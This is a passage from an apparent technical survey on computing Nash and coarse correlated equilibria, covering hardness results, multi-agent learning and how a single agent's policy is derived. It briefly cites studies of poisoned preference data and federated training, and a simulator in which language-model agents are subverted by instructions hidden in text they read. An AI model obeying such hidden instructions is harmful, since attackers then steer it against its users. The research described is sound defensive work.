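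Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers believe that some problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm (PPAD ≠ P), but nobody has proved it.

Approximate Nash equilibria are also hard to compute. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved hardness for ε-approximate equilibria when ε is exponentially small, and that Chen, Deng and Teng extended this to an ε that shrinks polynomially with the game's size. The hardness also persists when payoffs are not finely tuned. Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-hard after random noise of constant size is added to every payoff, although their proof uses randomised reductions.

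An approximate Nash equilibrium is easy to compute if the allowed error is large. Suppose a two-player game has payoffs between 0 and 1. The column player always plays a best response to some arbitrary row, and the row player tosses a coin between that row and a best response to the chosen column. Neither player can then gain more than ½ by deviating. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players is now about 0.31. For k players they cite a guarantee of 1 − 1/k, which is of little use when k is large because no player can ever gain more than 1.

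Lipton, Markakis and Mehta gave an algorithm of intermediate speed for two-player games when ε is small but fixed. If each player samples roughly log N / ε² actions from its equilibrium policy, where N is the number of actions, and then randomises evenly over the sample, the result is usually an ε-approximate equilibrium. The algorithm tries every possible sample of this size, which takes about N^(log N / ε²) steps. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of N but far more slowly than 2^N.

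Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so independent learners probably don't always reach one in a reasonable time. If they did, an analyst could compute one by simulating them. Hartline argues that if algorithms cannot generally find Nash equilibria, individuals can't either, since people also turn inputs into outputs. But hardness results concern the worst games of each size, and learners may easily reach a Nash equilibrium in the particular game an analyst cares about. In two-player zero-sum games, the computational argument for CCE doesn't apply, because linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium too.

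### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-hardness does not establish how slow an algorithm must be, so researchers made stronger assumptions to do that. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses each contain three variables or their negations. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is about 2^(n log log n / √log n), ignoring constants in the exponent. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards.

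The PPAD-hardness results still hold after the refutation of ETH, because they never assumed it. The refutation does affect some lower bounds for finding approximate Nash equilibria that meet an extra requirement, such as a nearly maximal total payoff or the lowest payoff for a chosen player. An analyst looking for the victim's worst Nash equilibrium would impose the second requirement. The proofs of these bounds turn a formula with n variables into a game with N actions, where N is about 2^√n. Since log N is then about √n, an algorithm that takes N^(log N) steps takes about 2ⁿ, and a much faster algorithm would have contradicted ETH.

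That contradiction has gone, but a polynomial-time algorithm for these equilibrium problems would still solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n steps, far faster than the new algorithm. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 instead of ETH. It proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−δ)) steps for any fixed δ above 0, and shows that many bounds based on ETH survive with a slightly smaller exponent. The same replacement works here, because an equilibrium algorithm with running time N^((log N)^(1−δ)) would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−δ/2)) steps, which would contradict the hypothesis. Quasi-polynomial time is therefore still close to the best possible for these problems if the hypothesis is true.

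*Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) explains that the method behind the ETH bounds did not carry over to finding an arbitrary approximate Nash equilibrium, because it relies on a theorem about NP problems that had no known counterpart for PPAD. Aviad Rubinstein instead assumed "ETH for PPAD", which states that EndOfALine takes 2^n steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where n now measures the size of the two circuits. Under this assumption, Rubinstein proved that for some fixed ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game takes N^((log N)^(1−o(1))) steps, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as N grows.

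Deng and colleagues point out that the new 3-SAT algorithms do not directly contradict ETH for PPAD in the version Rubinstein used, because that version already allows for savings of logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the algorithms save no more than that. But any 3-SAT algorithm can also solve EndOfALine, because a formula of length proportional to n can express the condition that a point is the end of a line. A version of ETH for PPAD that did not allow for logarithmic factors would therefore now be false. A future 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute both the version Rubinstein used and the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

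Recent work strengthens the conditional bounds. Deng and colleagues show that, under ETH for PPAD, finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time for every fixed ε below 1 once the game has enough players. The number of players needed depends on ε but not on the number of actions. This holds even if each payoff is 0 or 1 and the algorithm may leave a fixed fraction of the players dissatisfied. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) proves that the Lipton–Markakis–Mehta algorithm is essentially optimal for two players even as ε shrinks, provided it stays well above 1/√N.

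Golowich's result about equilibria assumes both ETH for PPAD and a conjecture called PCP for PPAD. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes the conjecture in terms of circuits whose gates must satisfy approximate constraints. Under the conjecture, finding an assignment remains PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail. OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in 2026, which would leave Golowich's bound dependent only on ETH for PPAD. The same paper's separate bound for free games, in which a referee questions two players independently, assumed ordinary ETH and needs a new assumption.

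### Where coarse correlated equilibria are hard too

CCEs are easy to compute largely because players may correlate their actions. When a game or a restriction on policies prevents correlation, computing an equilibrium can again be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) shows this for exact CEs in games written as trees of successive moves. Its hardness proof applies to equilibria with support of quadratic size. The proof adds a matching game to an ordinary two-player game, and a public coin toss decides which one the players play. The matching game forces their choices in the other game to be nearly independent, so those choices form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

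Backward induction doesn't work in discounted Markov games with an infinite horizon, because they have no last step to start from. An analyst might look instead for a stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities whenever play returns to a state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding an approximate stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard. The result holds for two players who take turns, with a constant discount factor and a constant permitted error.

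The weaker concept does not help because the players take turns. Only one player acts in each state, so a stationary policy has no simultaneous actions to correlate, and a stationary CCE is a stationary Nash equilibrium. The hardness disappears if the policy may also depend on the step number. With γ = ½ and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first ten steps add less than 0.002 to the discounted total, so an analyst can cut the game off there and work backwards. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang give a polynomial-time learning algorithm for such policies, but the players need shared randomness.

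The previous section noted that no efficient algorithm achieves low regret in Markov games against arbitrary opponents. One might hope that learners could at least do so against one another. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, by Foster, Golowich and Kakade, rules this out under the following conditions:

| Players | Policies in each episode | Assumption | Result |
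|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | Independent, depending only on the current state and step | PPAD ≠ P | No polynomial-time algorithm gives every player vanishing average regret |
| **3** | Independent, possibly depending on the history | Even randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all PPAD problems | The same |
| **m** | As in the row above, in a game whose rules the algorithm must discover by playing | None | The number of episodes must grow exponentially with m |

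The results in the first two rows hold even if the algorithm is given the whole game, and all three hold even if one central program sets everyone's policies. Regret here compares a player's reward with that of the best policy of any kind, including policies that depend on the history. An efficient algorithm does exist if the comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state and step, but this limit would be hard to justify against an attacker, who can use anything it has observed.

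The proof starts from the fact that a record of low-regret play is a CCE made up of a small number of independent policies, one for each episode. A player may be able to exploit such a mixture by watching the opponents' early moves, working out which policy they are using and responding to it. If no player can gain this way, the mixture must contain something close to a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find. The argument does not apply to backward induction because that method makes a new random draw in every state.

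V-learning runs in polynomial time, and its agents act independently while they train. These results therefore imply that the agents' policies during training cannot all have low regret if PPAD ≠ P.

### Learning from corrupted preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows what an analyst gains and loses by moving from Nash equilibrium to CCE. In its model, n agents learn from a stored dataset of m human judgements. Each entry contains two trajectories (records of the states and actions in an episode) and a label for each agent showing which trajectory that agent prefers. The labels are noisy: if the first trajectory is worth x more to an agent than the second, that agent's label favours the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 73% when x is 1. Episodes last H steps, and the rewards and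 transition probabilities depend linearly on d known features of the state and joint action.

The attacker sees the entire clean dataset and can change the trajectories and labels however it likes in a fraction ε of the entries, where ε is less than one half. Because the attacker is not a player in the game, the equilibrium limits only what each agent could gain by changing its own strategy, and the estimation method has to handle the corrupted data. That method takes ε as an input, so the defender needs some idea of how much of the data is corrupt.

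How much damage the attacker can do depends on what the clean data contain. Under uniform coverage, the data vary enough in every direction of the feature space to estimate all the rewards and transitions. Unilateral coverage requires only adequate data on one Nash equilibrium and on everything that could happen if a single player deviated from it. Data on the equilibrium alone would not be enough, because the learner could not tell whether a player would gain by deviating.

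All three of the paper's algorithms begin by estimating each agent's rewards with a trimmed form of logistic regression, which limits the influence of suspicious entries. For each agent, they then estimate an optimistic value for its best deviation and a pessimistic value for following the proposed policy. The difference between these values, summed over the agents, estimates the Nash gap, which is the total that agents could gain by deviating individually. The first two algorithms choose the independent policies with the smallest estimated gap.

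Under unilateral coverage, many reward functions fit the data about equally well. The learner therefore looks for one that makes the gap large, by repeatedly adjusting the rewards in the direction that increases the gap. It cannot calculate this direction exactly, so it uses the average difference in features between the two policies that generated the data as an estimate. This estimate is biased, but Nika and colleagues prove that it is accurate enough.

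These are their error bounds, leaving out logarithms, coverage constants and, in the third column, powers of d:

| Equilibrium and coverage | Error from corruption | Other error |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash, uniform** | H n ε^(1−o(1)) | H² n / √m |
| **Nash, unilateral** | H^(5/2) n d^(3/4) √ε | H² n / √m |
| **CCE, unilateral** | H^(5/2) n d^(3/4) √ε | H² n / √m + H n² / T |

Under uniform coverage, the error is almost proportional to the corrupted fraction. The full theorem also multiplies that fraction by a factor that grows like e^H, which is about 22,000 when H is ten steps. The paper's summary of its bounds omits this factor. Under unilateral coverage, the error grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction, so halving the error requires cutting the corruption to a quarter. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could avoid the square root.

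The first two algorithms are impractical because they evaluate every joint policy. The third works backwards from the last step and runs Optimistic Hedge for T rounds on the estimated payoffs in each state. This adds only the term H n² / T, which the learner can shrink by running more rounds. The total running time is quasi-polynomial. The factor that appears to dominate it is (nd)^(log(1/ε)), which exceeds a billion for four agents, 25 features and 1% corruption if the logarithm is natural. The equilibrium computation itself takes time proportional to T and to the largest number of actions any one agent has.

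The last two rows of the table depend on ε in the same way, but they bound different gaps. The CCE gap measures how much players could gain by abandoning a joint plan in advance, and that plan may rely on correlation. In chicken, the mediator's distribution from the previous section has a CCE gap of 0. Without the mediator, if each driver swerved independently with the same overall probability, ¾, each could gain 0.1875 by always going straight, giving a Nash gap of 0.375. The third algorithm is therefore faster but has a weaker guarantee. It still needs data that cover a Nash equilibrium, even though it no longer searches for one. Nika and colleagues leave experiments to future work, so nobody has yet shown how the method performs on real preference data.

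### Uncertain environments

A robust Markov game deals with a different threat, an environment that differs from the one the agents trained in. Each player judges a policy by its value under the worst transition probabilities or rewards within a specified range. In a robust CCE, no player can raise this worst-case value by switching in advance to a policy of its own.

Uncertain rewards make Nash equilibrium less attractive even in zero-sum games. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves that finding a robust Nash equilibrium can be PPAD-hard in such a game, even with only two players and one step. The worst-case rewards are different for each player, so the players' worst-case payoffs no longer add up to zero.

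Work on robust CCE has focused on how much data it requires. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) defines each player's range of possible environments around its own action and the others' expected behaviour. With access to a simulator, the paper's algorithm then needs an amount of data that grows with the sum of the players' action counts, rather than with the product, as earlier methods required. For ten players with ten actions each, this reduces the relevant factor from ten billion to 100.

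Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, study agents that must learn by interacting with the environment. They show that efficient learning can be impossible without further assumptions, because the worst-case environment may contain states that the agents rarely see in training. They give an efficient algorithm for robust CCE under an assumption about the lowest values in the game. None of these guarantees covers an attacker who can push the environment outside the specified range.

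### What attacker–defender studies choose

Two studies from autumn 2026 still use Nash equilibrium, and both analyze games small enough to solve. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) considers vehicles that jointly train a detector of false safety messages. The attacker alters harmless training examples to resemble malicious ones but keeps their labels, so the detector learns to let malicious messages through. The attacker chooses whether to attack, and the defender chooses whether to run a filter. Attacks succeed with probability r without the filter and s with it. Attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by a, and running the filter lowers the defender's by d.

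When a lies between s and r and d is less than r − s, the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. The attacker attacks with probability d/(r − s), and the defender runs the filter with probability (r − a)/(r − s). If r is 0.8, s is 0.2, a is 0.4 and d is 0.15, these probabilities are ¼ and ⅔. On average, the attacker earns 0 and the defender loses 0.2.

A CCE analysis would give the same answers. The game has two actions per player, so every CCE is a CE. In the mixed case, the four conditions for a CE can hold only if all of them are equalities, so the Nash equilibrium is the only solution. For other costs, apart from exact ties, one player has a strictly dominant action and the other has a single best response to it, so the equilibrium is again unique.

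Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, study games whose payoffs come from simulating an attack on a computer network. One of their simulators contains language-model agents that an attacker can subvert by hiding instructions in the text they read. The researchers start with a few policies for each player, find a Nash equilibrium among them, train a new best response for each player and repeat. Finding each equilibrium takes milliseconds, so PPAD-hardness is not the obstacle in practice. Estimating the payoffs takes much longer because every pair of policies needs many simulation runs. They shorten this step by simulating the pairs that matter most to the equilibrium and predicting the payoffs for the rest.

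They choose Nash equilibrium because the defender can deploy its own policy independently, and because the equilibrium's exploitability, the most either player could gain by deviating, limits the attacker's gain. But their games are not zero-sum, so exploitability does not limit the defender's loss. An attacker that gives up some of its own payoff, or whose goals differ from those in the model, could cause a loss larger than the exploitability.

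## How is one player's policy derived from a joint distribution?

A CCE is a joint distribution over all players' actions, but a developer who deploys a single agent controls only that agent's actions, so the agent needs its own policy. The usual choice is the marginal policy, which gives each of the agent's actions the total probability of all the combinations of actions that include it.

### Summing over the other players

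Let σ again be the joint distribution. Player i's marginal policy is

πᵢ(aᵢ) = Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use this definition for agents that train against copies of themselves. To apply it, the analyst picks one of the player's actions, finds every combination in which the player takes that action, and adds up their probabilities. Doing this for each action gives a complete policy. Its probabilities add up to 1 because each combination counts exactly once.

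With two players, the marginal policies are the row and column totals of a table. This is the mediator's distribution for the game of chicken, in which mutual swerving pays 6 each, a driver who goes straight alone gets 7 and leaves the other 2, and a crash pays 0:

| | Swerve | Straight | Row driver's marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| **Straight** | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Column driver's marginal** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

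Each driver swerves with probability ¾. If the drivers draw their actions independently, both swerve with probability 9/16, each goes straight alone with probability 3/16, and they crash with probability 1/16. The row driver's expected payoff is (9 × 6 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 7 + 1 × 0)/16 = 5.0625, compared with 5.25 under the mediator, who never tells both drivers to go straight.

These marginals are not a Nash equilibrium. Against an opponent who swerves with probability ¾, always swerving has an expected payoff of ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 2 = 5, and always going straight has an expected payoff of ¾ × 7 = 5.25, so both drivers would rather go straight. The two actions have equal expected payoffs only if the opponent swerves with probability ⅔, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

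Going straight also earns 5.25 against a driver who obeys the mediator. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, proves that this holds in every two-player game: a fixed action earns the same against the joint distribution as against the other player's marginal policy. A player who ignores its recommendation gets nothing out of the correlation, so removing the correlation costs it nothing. Only the payoff from complying changes. A player's gain from its best fixed action, once both players use their marginals, is therefore the sum of two terms:

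(best fixed action − payoff in the CCE) + (payoff in the CCE − payoff under the marginals).

The first term is never positive, by the definition of a CCE. In chicken it is 0, so a player can recover the whole loss of 0.1875 in the second term by deviating. In the matching game from the previous section, both players earn 1 if they choose the same action. Suppose the actions are a and b, and a mediator tosses a coin to decide whether to tell both players to play a or both to play b. A player earns 1 by obeying and ½ by always playing the same action, so the first term is −½. Under the marginals the players match only half the time and earn ½, so the second term is ½. The terms cancel, so the marginals are a Nash equilibrium, although the players earn half as much as under the CCE.

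### The joint marginal of everyone else

Some papers use "marginal" for a different object, the joint distribution of all the players except one:

σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum now runs over player i's own actions. This joint marginal is what the CCE condition uses, because player i's payoff from a fixed action b is Σ σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ). Liu and Lai call this object a "marginal policy" and let it depend on a random signal that the players share. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* calls it a "marginal strategy".

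With two players, the joint marginal over the other players is the opponent's marginal policy. With three or more, it preserves the correlation between the other players' actions, which their separate marginal policies lose. Suppose a trader faces two attackers, each of whom picks one of two exchanges. If the trader trades, it loses 1 when the attackers pick the same exchange and gains 2 when they pick different ones. If it stays out, it earns 0. Each attacker earns 1 if both pick the same exchange while the trader trades, and 0 otherwise.

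In one CCE, the trader stays out and the two attackers flip a shared coin to choose the same exchange. The trader would lose 1 every time it traded, so it has no reason to deviate. Each attacker's marginal policy is an even split between the exchanges, and if the attackers chose independently, they would pick the same one only half the time. A trader that knew only these marginals would therefore expect to earn ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½ from trading. It would trade and lose 1 every time, because the attackers' choices are correlated.

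### Shared seeds in Markov games

If a correlated policy makes a fresh draw in every state, as in backward induction, the analyst can apply the sum separately at each state and step. Learning algorithms often produce more complicated policies. Jin and colleagues let a policy depend on the history of the episode and on a random seed drawn once at the start. All players share one seed in a correlated policy, while each player has an independent seed in a product policy.

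In V-learning, the seed lets the agents replay the same training episodes. They start from a randomly chosen episode. At each step, they pick one of their visits to the current state from before the chosen episode and play the policies they were using at that visit. The episode containing that visit becomes the chosen episode for the next step. More recent visits are more likely to be picked. With two-step episodes and three earlier visits, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, from oldest to newest.

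The agents need one round of communication before each episode to share the seed. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021), which builds its policy in a similar way, notes that the common seed replaces the trusted mediator. The method is still used in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, which also reconstructs its correlated policy by sampling past training episodes.

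To play its marginal policy, an agent can draw a seed privately and follow its own part of the procedure. It chooses among the same complete plans with the same probabilities as before, but its choice is no longer correlated with the other agents' choices. Jin and colleagues run V-learning this way in two-player zero-sum games, where the agents do not need the correlation.

The agent's actions at different steps may still be correlated, because they all depend on the same seed. Suppose half the seeds make it go left twice and the other half make it go right twice. A policy that goes left with probability ½ independently at each step would sometimes go left and then right, which the original policy never does.

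### Weighting each policy by its reach

Storing thousands of old policies is awkward, so an analyst may want to merge them into one set of action probabilities per state. A plain average is wrong because some policies reach a state more often than others.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to use either of two policies. The first always reaches a certain state and plays left there. The second reaches it one time in three and plays right. Over 600 episodes, the agent uses each policy 300 times, reaching the state 300 times with the first and 100 times with the second. It plays left on 300 of these 400 visits, so a single policy that merges the two should play left there with probability ¾. A plain average of the two policies would give ½. Since the merged agent reaches the state in two thirds of episodes, the plain average would make it play right there in a third of all episodes, compared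 with a sixth under the original mixture.

In general, let wₖ be the probability of using policy k. Let ρₖ(h) be the product of the probabilities that policy k gives to the player's own earlier actions in the history h. The merged policy is

π(a | h) = Σ wₖ ρₖ(h) πₖ(a | h) / Σ wₖ ρₖ(h),

where both sums run over the policies k. In the example, left gets (½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = ¾.

Software for sequential games often does this weighting automatically by storing policies in sequence form, which Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) describe in *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria*. The weight of each sequence of the player's own actions is the product of their probabilities. The probability of an action is the weight of the sequence that ends with it, divided by the weight of the sequence that leads up to it. The first policy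 above gives weight 1 to arriving and weight 1 to arriving then playing left. The second gives weight ⅓ to arriving and weight ⅓ to arriving then playing right. The average weights are ⅔ for arriving, ½ for arriving then playing left and ⅙ for arriving then playing right. Dividing the last two by ⅔ gives probabilities of ¾ for left and ¼ for right.

The weights count only the player's own contribution to reaching the state. If the second policy reached the state less often because the training opponent blocked the way, the correct answer would be ½, since a new opponent might not block it. Counting actions in training logs may therefore give the wrong marginal policy, because the logs also reflect what the opponents did.

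The formula reproduces the original mixture exactly if the player remembers its own past actions and observations, a result known as Kuhn's theorem. In a Markov game, many histories can lead to the same state, and the merged policy may need different action probabilities for each history. Using a single set of probabilities for each state generally changes the agent's behaviour.

### What is lost when learners keep only averages

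No-regret learners produce a CCE as the record of their joint play, but many programs save only each player's average policy. Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games*, show the problem in a game with two actions each:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players choose Left in odd rounds and Right in even rounds. Each earns 1 every round, the most the game offers, so neither has any regret. Each player's average policy is an even split between Left and Right. If the players follow these average policies independently, each earns ¾ on average, and either could earn 1 by always choosing Left. The record of play is therefore a CCE, but the product of the average policies is not. A program keeps the correlation only if it multiplies the players' policies together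 within each round before averaging over rounds.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for poker, runs a separate no-regret learner at every decision point and saves only the average policies, so it loses the record of which policies the players used together. Celli and colleagues compared it with two variants that keep this joint record. In CFR-S, each player draws a complete plan in every round, with one action for each decision it might face, and the program records the combination of plans. CFR-Jr avoids sampling by converting each round's policies into probabilities over complete plans, multiplying these across players, and averaging the results over rounds.

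The conversion must be efficient because even the smallest games in the experiments have more than 10²⁰ combinations of plans. It starts from the probability with which the player's own choices lead to each possible ending. Each pass finds, for every plan, the smallest probability still unassigned among the endings that plan could lead to. It then picks the plan for which this probability is largest, assigns that probability to the plan, and subtracts it from each ending the plan could lead to.

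Suppose a poker player bets half the time with a high card and a quarter of the time with a low card, and otherwise folds. The first pass could give probability ½ to the plan "bet high, fold low". That uses up all the probability of betting with a high card and leaves ½ for folding a high card, ¼ for betting with a low card and ¼ for folding a low card. The next two passes give ¼ to "fold high, bet low" and ¼ to "fold both". Each pass uses up the remaining probability of at least one ending, so there are never more plans than endings.

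Celli and colleagues tested the methods on three-player poker, randomly generated games and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards to win prize cards. In a two-player version of Goofspiel that is not zero-sum, ordinary CFR's average policies were much further from a CCE than either variant's results. On a sequential version of a game by Lloyd Shapley, known for making learners cycle, CFR kept cycling while CFR-Jr came close to a CCE within a few iterations. The researchers adjusted the payoffs so that uniform play was not a CCE, because otherwise the averages might have seemed close to a CCE by chance.

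The two variants took very different times to bring the largest gain from deviating below 0.5% of the payoff range:

| Game | CFR-S | CFR-Jr |
|---|---|---|
| **Three-player Kuhn poker, 6 ranks** | 9 h 15 min | 13 s |
| **Three-player Leduc poker, 4 ranks** | over 24 h | about 6 h |
| **Two-player Goofspiel, ties discarded** | 3 h 28 min | 56 min |

Celli and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that CFR-Jr is consistently faster. When they required a gain ten times smaller in the same Goofspiel game, CFR-S finished in 4 hours 17 minutes, but CFR-Jr did not finish within 24 hours.

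CFR-Jr recovers the equilibrium that is lost when each player's strategy is averaged separately, but this equilibrium specifies what all the players do together, so one agent cannot carry it out alone.

### Training learners to correlate less

Another approach is to look for a CCE with little correlation between the players' actions, so that little is lost when their policies are separated. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to predict each player's next regrets, and the learner acts as though it had already observed them. As long as the predictions are bounded, the learner's regret vanishes whatever the network predicts, so play still approaches a CCE. The network is trained on many games to reduce the difference between the joint record of play and the play that the separate average policies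 would produce.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only when two distributions are identical, measures this difference. If the divergence is at most ε and the largest absolute payoff is M, a player who deviates from the average policies can gain at most 2M√(2ε) plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T. The bound can be very loose. For the mediator's distribution in chicken, ε is about 0.085 and M is 7, so the bound is about 5.8, while the true gain is 0.1875.

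Their first experiment used variants of Shapley's original game, in which two players have three actions each. Many learners settle into a CCE that spreads play evenly over six of the game's nine cells. In the original game, the marginals of this CCE happen to be a Nash equilibrium, so the researchers changed one cell's payoffs by a random amount to break the symmetry. They then measured how often each method's average policies came close to a Nash equilibrium within 16,384 rounds. Plain Hedge always got within 0.001, but got within 0.00001 in only 25% of games. The better of the two trained learners got within 0.00001 in every game.

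In two-player Leduc poker, with the tie rules changed so that the game was no longer zero-sum, the better trained learner met the stricter target in 96% of games, compared with 16% for the best existing method. The improvement depends on the games resembling those used in training. When Sychrovský and colleagues changed the payoffs in Shapley's game in the opposite direction from the training examples, the trained learners no longer converged to a Nash equilibrium. An attacker who alters the payoffs could have the same effect. The guarantee also assumes that every player has low regret, and an attacker may not have low regret.

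### When the shared signal is missing

Few learning agents have a real mediator. MacQueen and Wright point out that the correlation between agents' actions usually comes from a shared training history, in which each agent repeatedly adjusted to what the others had just done. New opponents did not share that history, so they cannot condition their actions on it. Crediting a deployed agent with its CCE payoff therefore assumes that the signal or history behind the correlation is still available.

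The opponents may also have learned a different equilibrium. In the two-action matching game, an example from MacQueen and Wright, both players may learn to choose a in one training run and b in another. A row player from the first run and a column player from the second always mismatch and earn 0, even though each did perfectly in training. An agent that keeps learning may eventually become correlated with its new opponents, but at first it has only its marginal policy.

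As Garrido-Merchán notes, correlation means that the agents can no longer carry out their policies independently. Keeping the old seed in use does not solve this when an opponent is an attacker, because the attacker has no reason to follow its own part of the plan and may be able to predict the victim's moves if it can read the seed. For example, in the CCE of rock-paper-scissors where the players always tie, an attacker who sees the signal knows what the victim will play and wins every round. If the victim instead draws privately from its marginal policy, which plays each action a third of the time, the attacker can at best break even on average.

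## What does the derived policy guarantee against an adversary?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the marginal policy from a CCE is also a maximin policy, so no opponent can push the agent's average payoff below the value of the game. With three or more players, this guarantee can fail even if the payoffs sum to zero. It also fails if training stops well short of an equilibrium, as attacks on trained agents have repeatedly shown.

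### Two-player zero-sum games

Let σ be an ε-approximate CCE of a two-player zero-sum game, with marginal policies x for the row player and y for the column player. Let u be the row player's payoff and v its average under σ. A fixed action earns the same against σ as against the other player's marginal policy, so the CCE conditions become

u(a, y) ≤ v + ε for every row a,

u(x, b) ≥ v − ε for every column b.

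The second line is the column player's condition with the signs reversed. Averaging the first line over the rows, with the probabilities in x, shows that u(x, y) is at most v + ε. Averaging the second over the columns shows that u(x, y) is at least v − ε. Against y, the row player therefore earns at least v − ε by playing x and at most v + ε by deviating, so it can gain at most 2ε. The same bound holds for the column player, so the marginals are a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, as MacQueen proves.

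Each marginal policy is also nearly maximin. Against y, some row earns at least V, the value of the game, and no row earns more than v + ε, so V is at most v + ε. Since x earns at least v − ε against every column, it guarantees at least V − 2ε.

The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. Suppose the players of matching pennies win or lose ε instead of 1, and the row player may also pass, which earns it 2ε whatever the column player does. A mediator tells both players to play heads or both to play tails, each with probability ½, so the row player earns ε. The row player could gain ε by always passing, and the column player could gain ε on average by always playing heads or always playing tails. If the players instead randomise independently with the same probabilities, the row player earns 0 on average and can gain 2ε by passing.

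For example, after two Hedge learners play 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, each has an expected average regret of at most 0.042, by the bound given earlier. Either learner's average policy therefore loses at most about 0.084 per round against any opponent.

This guarantee depends on the training opponent's regret as well as the agent's own. If the row player's regret is at most ε₁ and the column player's is at most ε₂, then by the same argument x guarantees V − ε₁ − ε₂. An agent that trains against someone who always plays rock will learn to play paper and have almost no regret, but it will lose every round to an attacker who plays scissors.

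### Vulnerability and polymatrix games

MacQueen and Wright measure how badly new opponents could hurt an agent by its vulnerability. Let s be the list of everyone's marginal policies, and let S′ be the set of policies that the other players might adopt instead. Player i's vulnerability is

Vulᵢ(s, S′) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ),

where the minimum runs over all s′₋ᵢ in S′. In chicken, for example, each driver's marginal policy earns 5.0625 against the other's but only 1.5 against a driver who always goes straight, so its vulnerability is 3.5625.

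MacQueen and Wright assume that the new opponents act independently. If S′ contains every policy, this makes no difference, because there is always a fixed combination of actions that does the most damage, and the opponents can agree on it beforehand. Correlation between the opponents' actions can matter if S′ contains only certain mixed policies, as it did for the trader who faced two attackers on two exchanges.

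In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one action and plays it in a separate two-player game against each of its neighbours. Its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from these games. The game is constant-sum if all the players' payoffs add up to the same number, c, whatever actions they choose.

In a constant-sum polymatrix game with n players, the marginals of an ε-approximate CCE form an nε-approximate Nash equilibrium. A player's expected payoff from a fixed action is a sum of terms that each depend on one opponent, so correlation among the opponents does not affect it. By the CCE conditions, each player's best fixed action earns at most ε more than the player earns in the CCE. The payoffs from these actions therefore add up to at most c + nε, where c is the constant total payoff. The players' payoffs under the marginals add up to c, so their largest possible gains from deviating add up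 to at most nε. None of these gains is negative, so no single player can gain more than nε.

With two players, this is the same 2ε result. But a Nash equilibrium of a polymatrix game with three or more players need not consist of maximin policies, so a player who follows it may get less than their maximin value if other players deviate.

### When two opponents change course together

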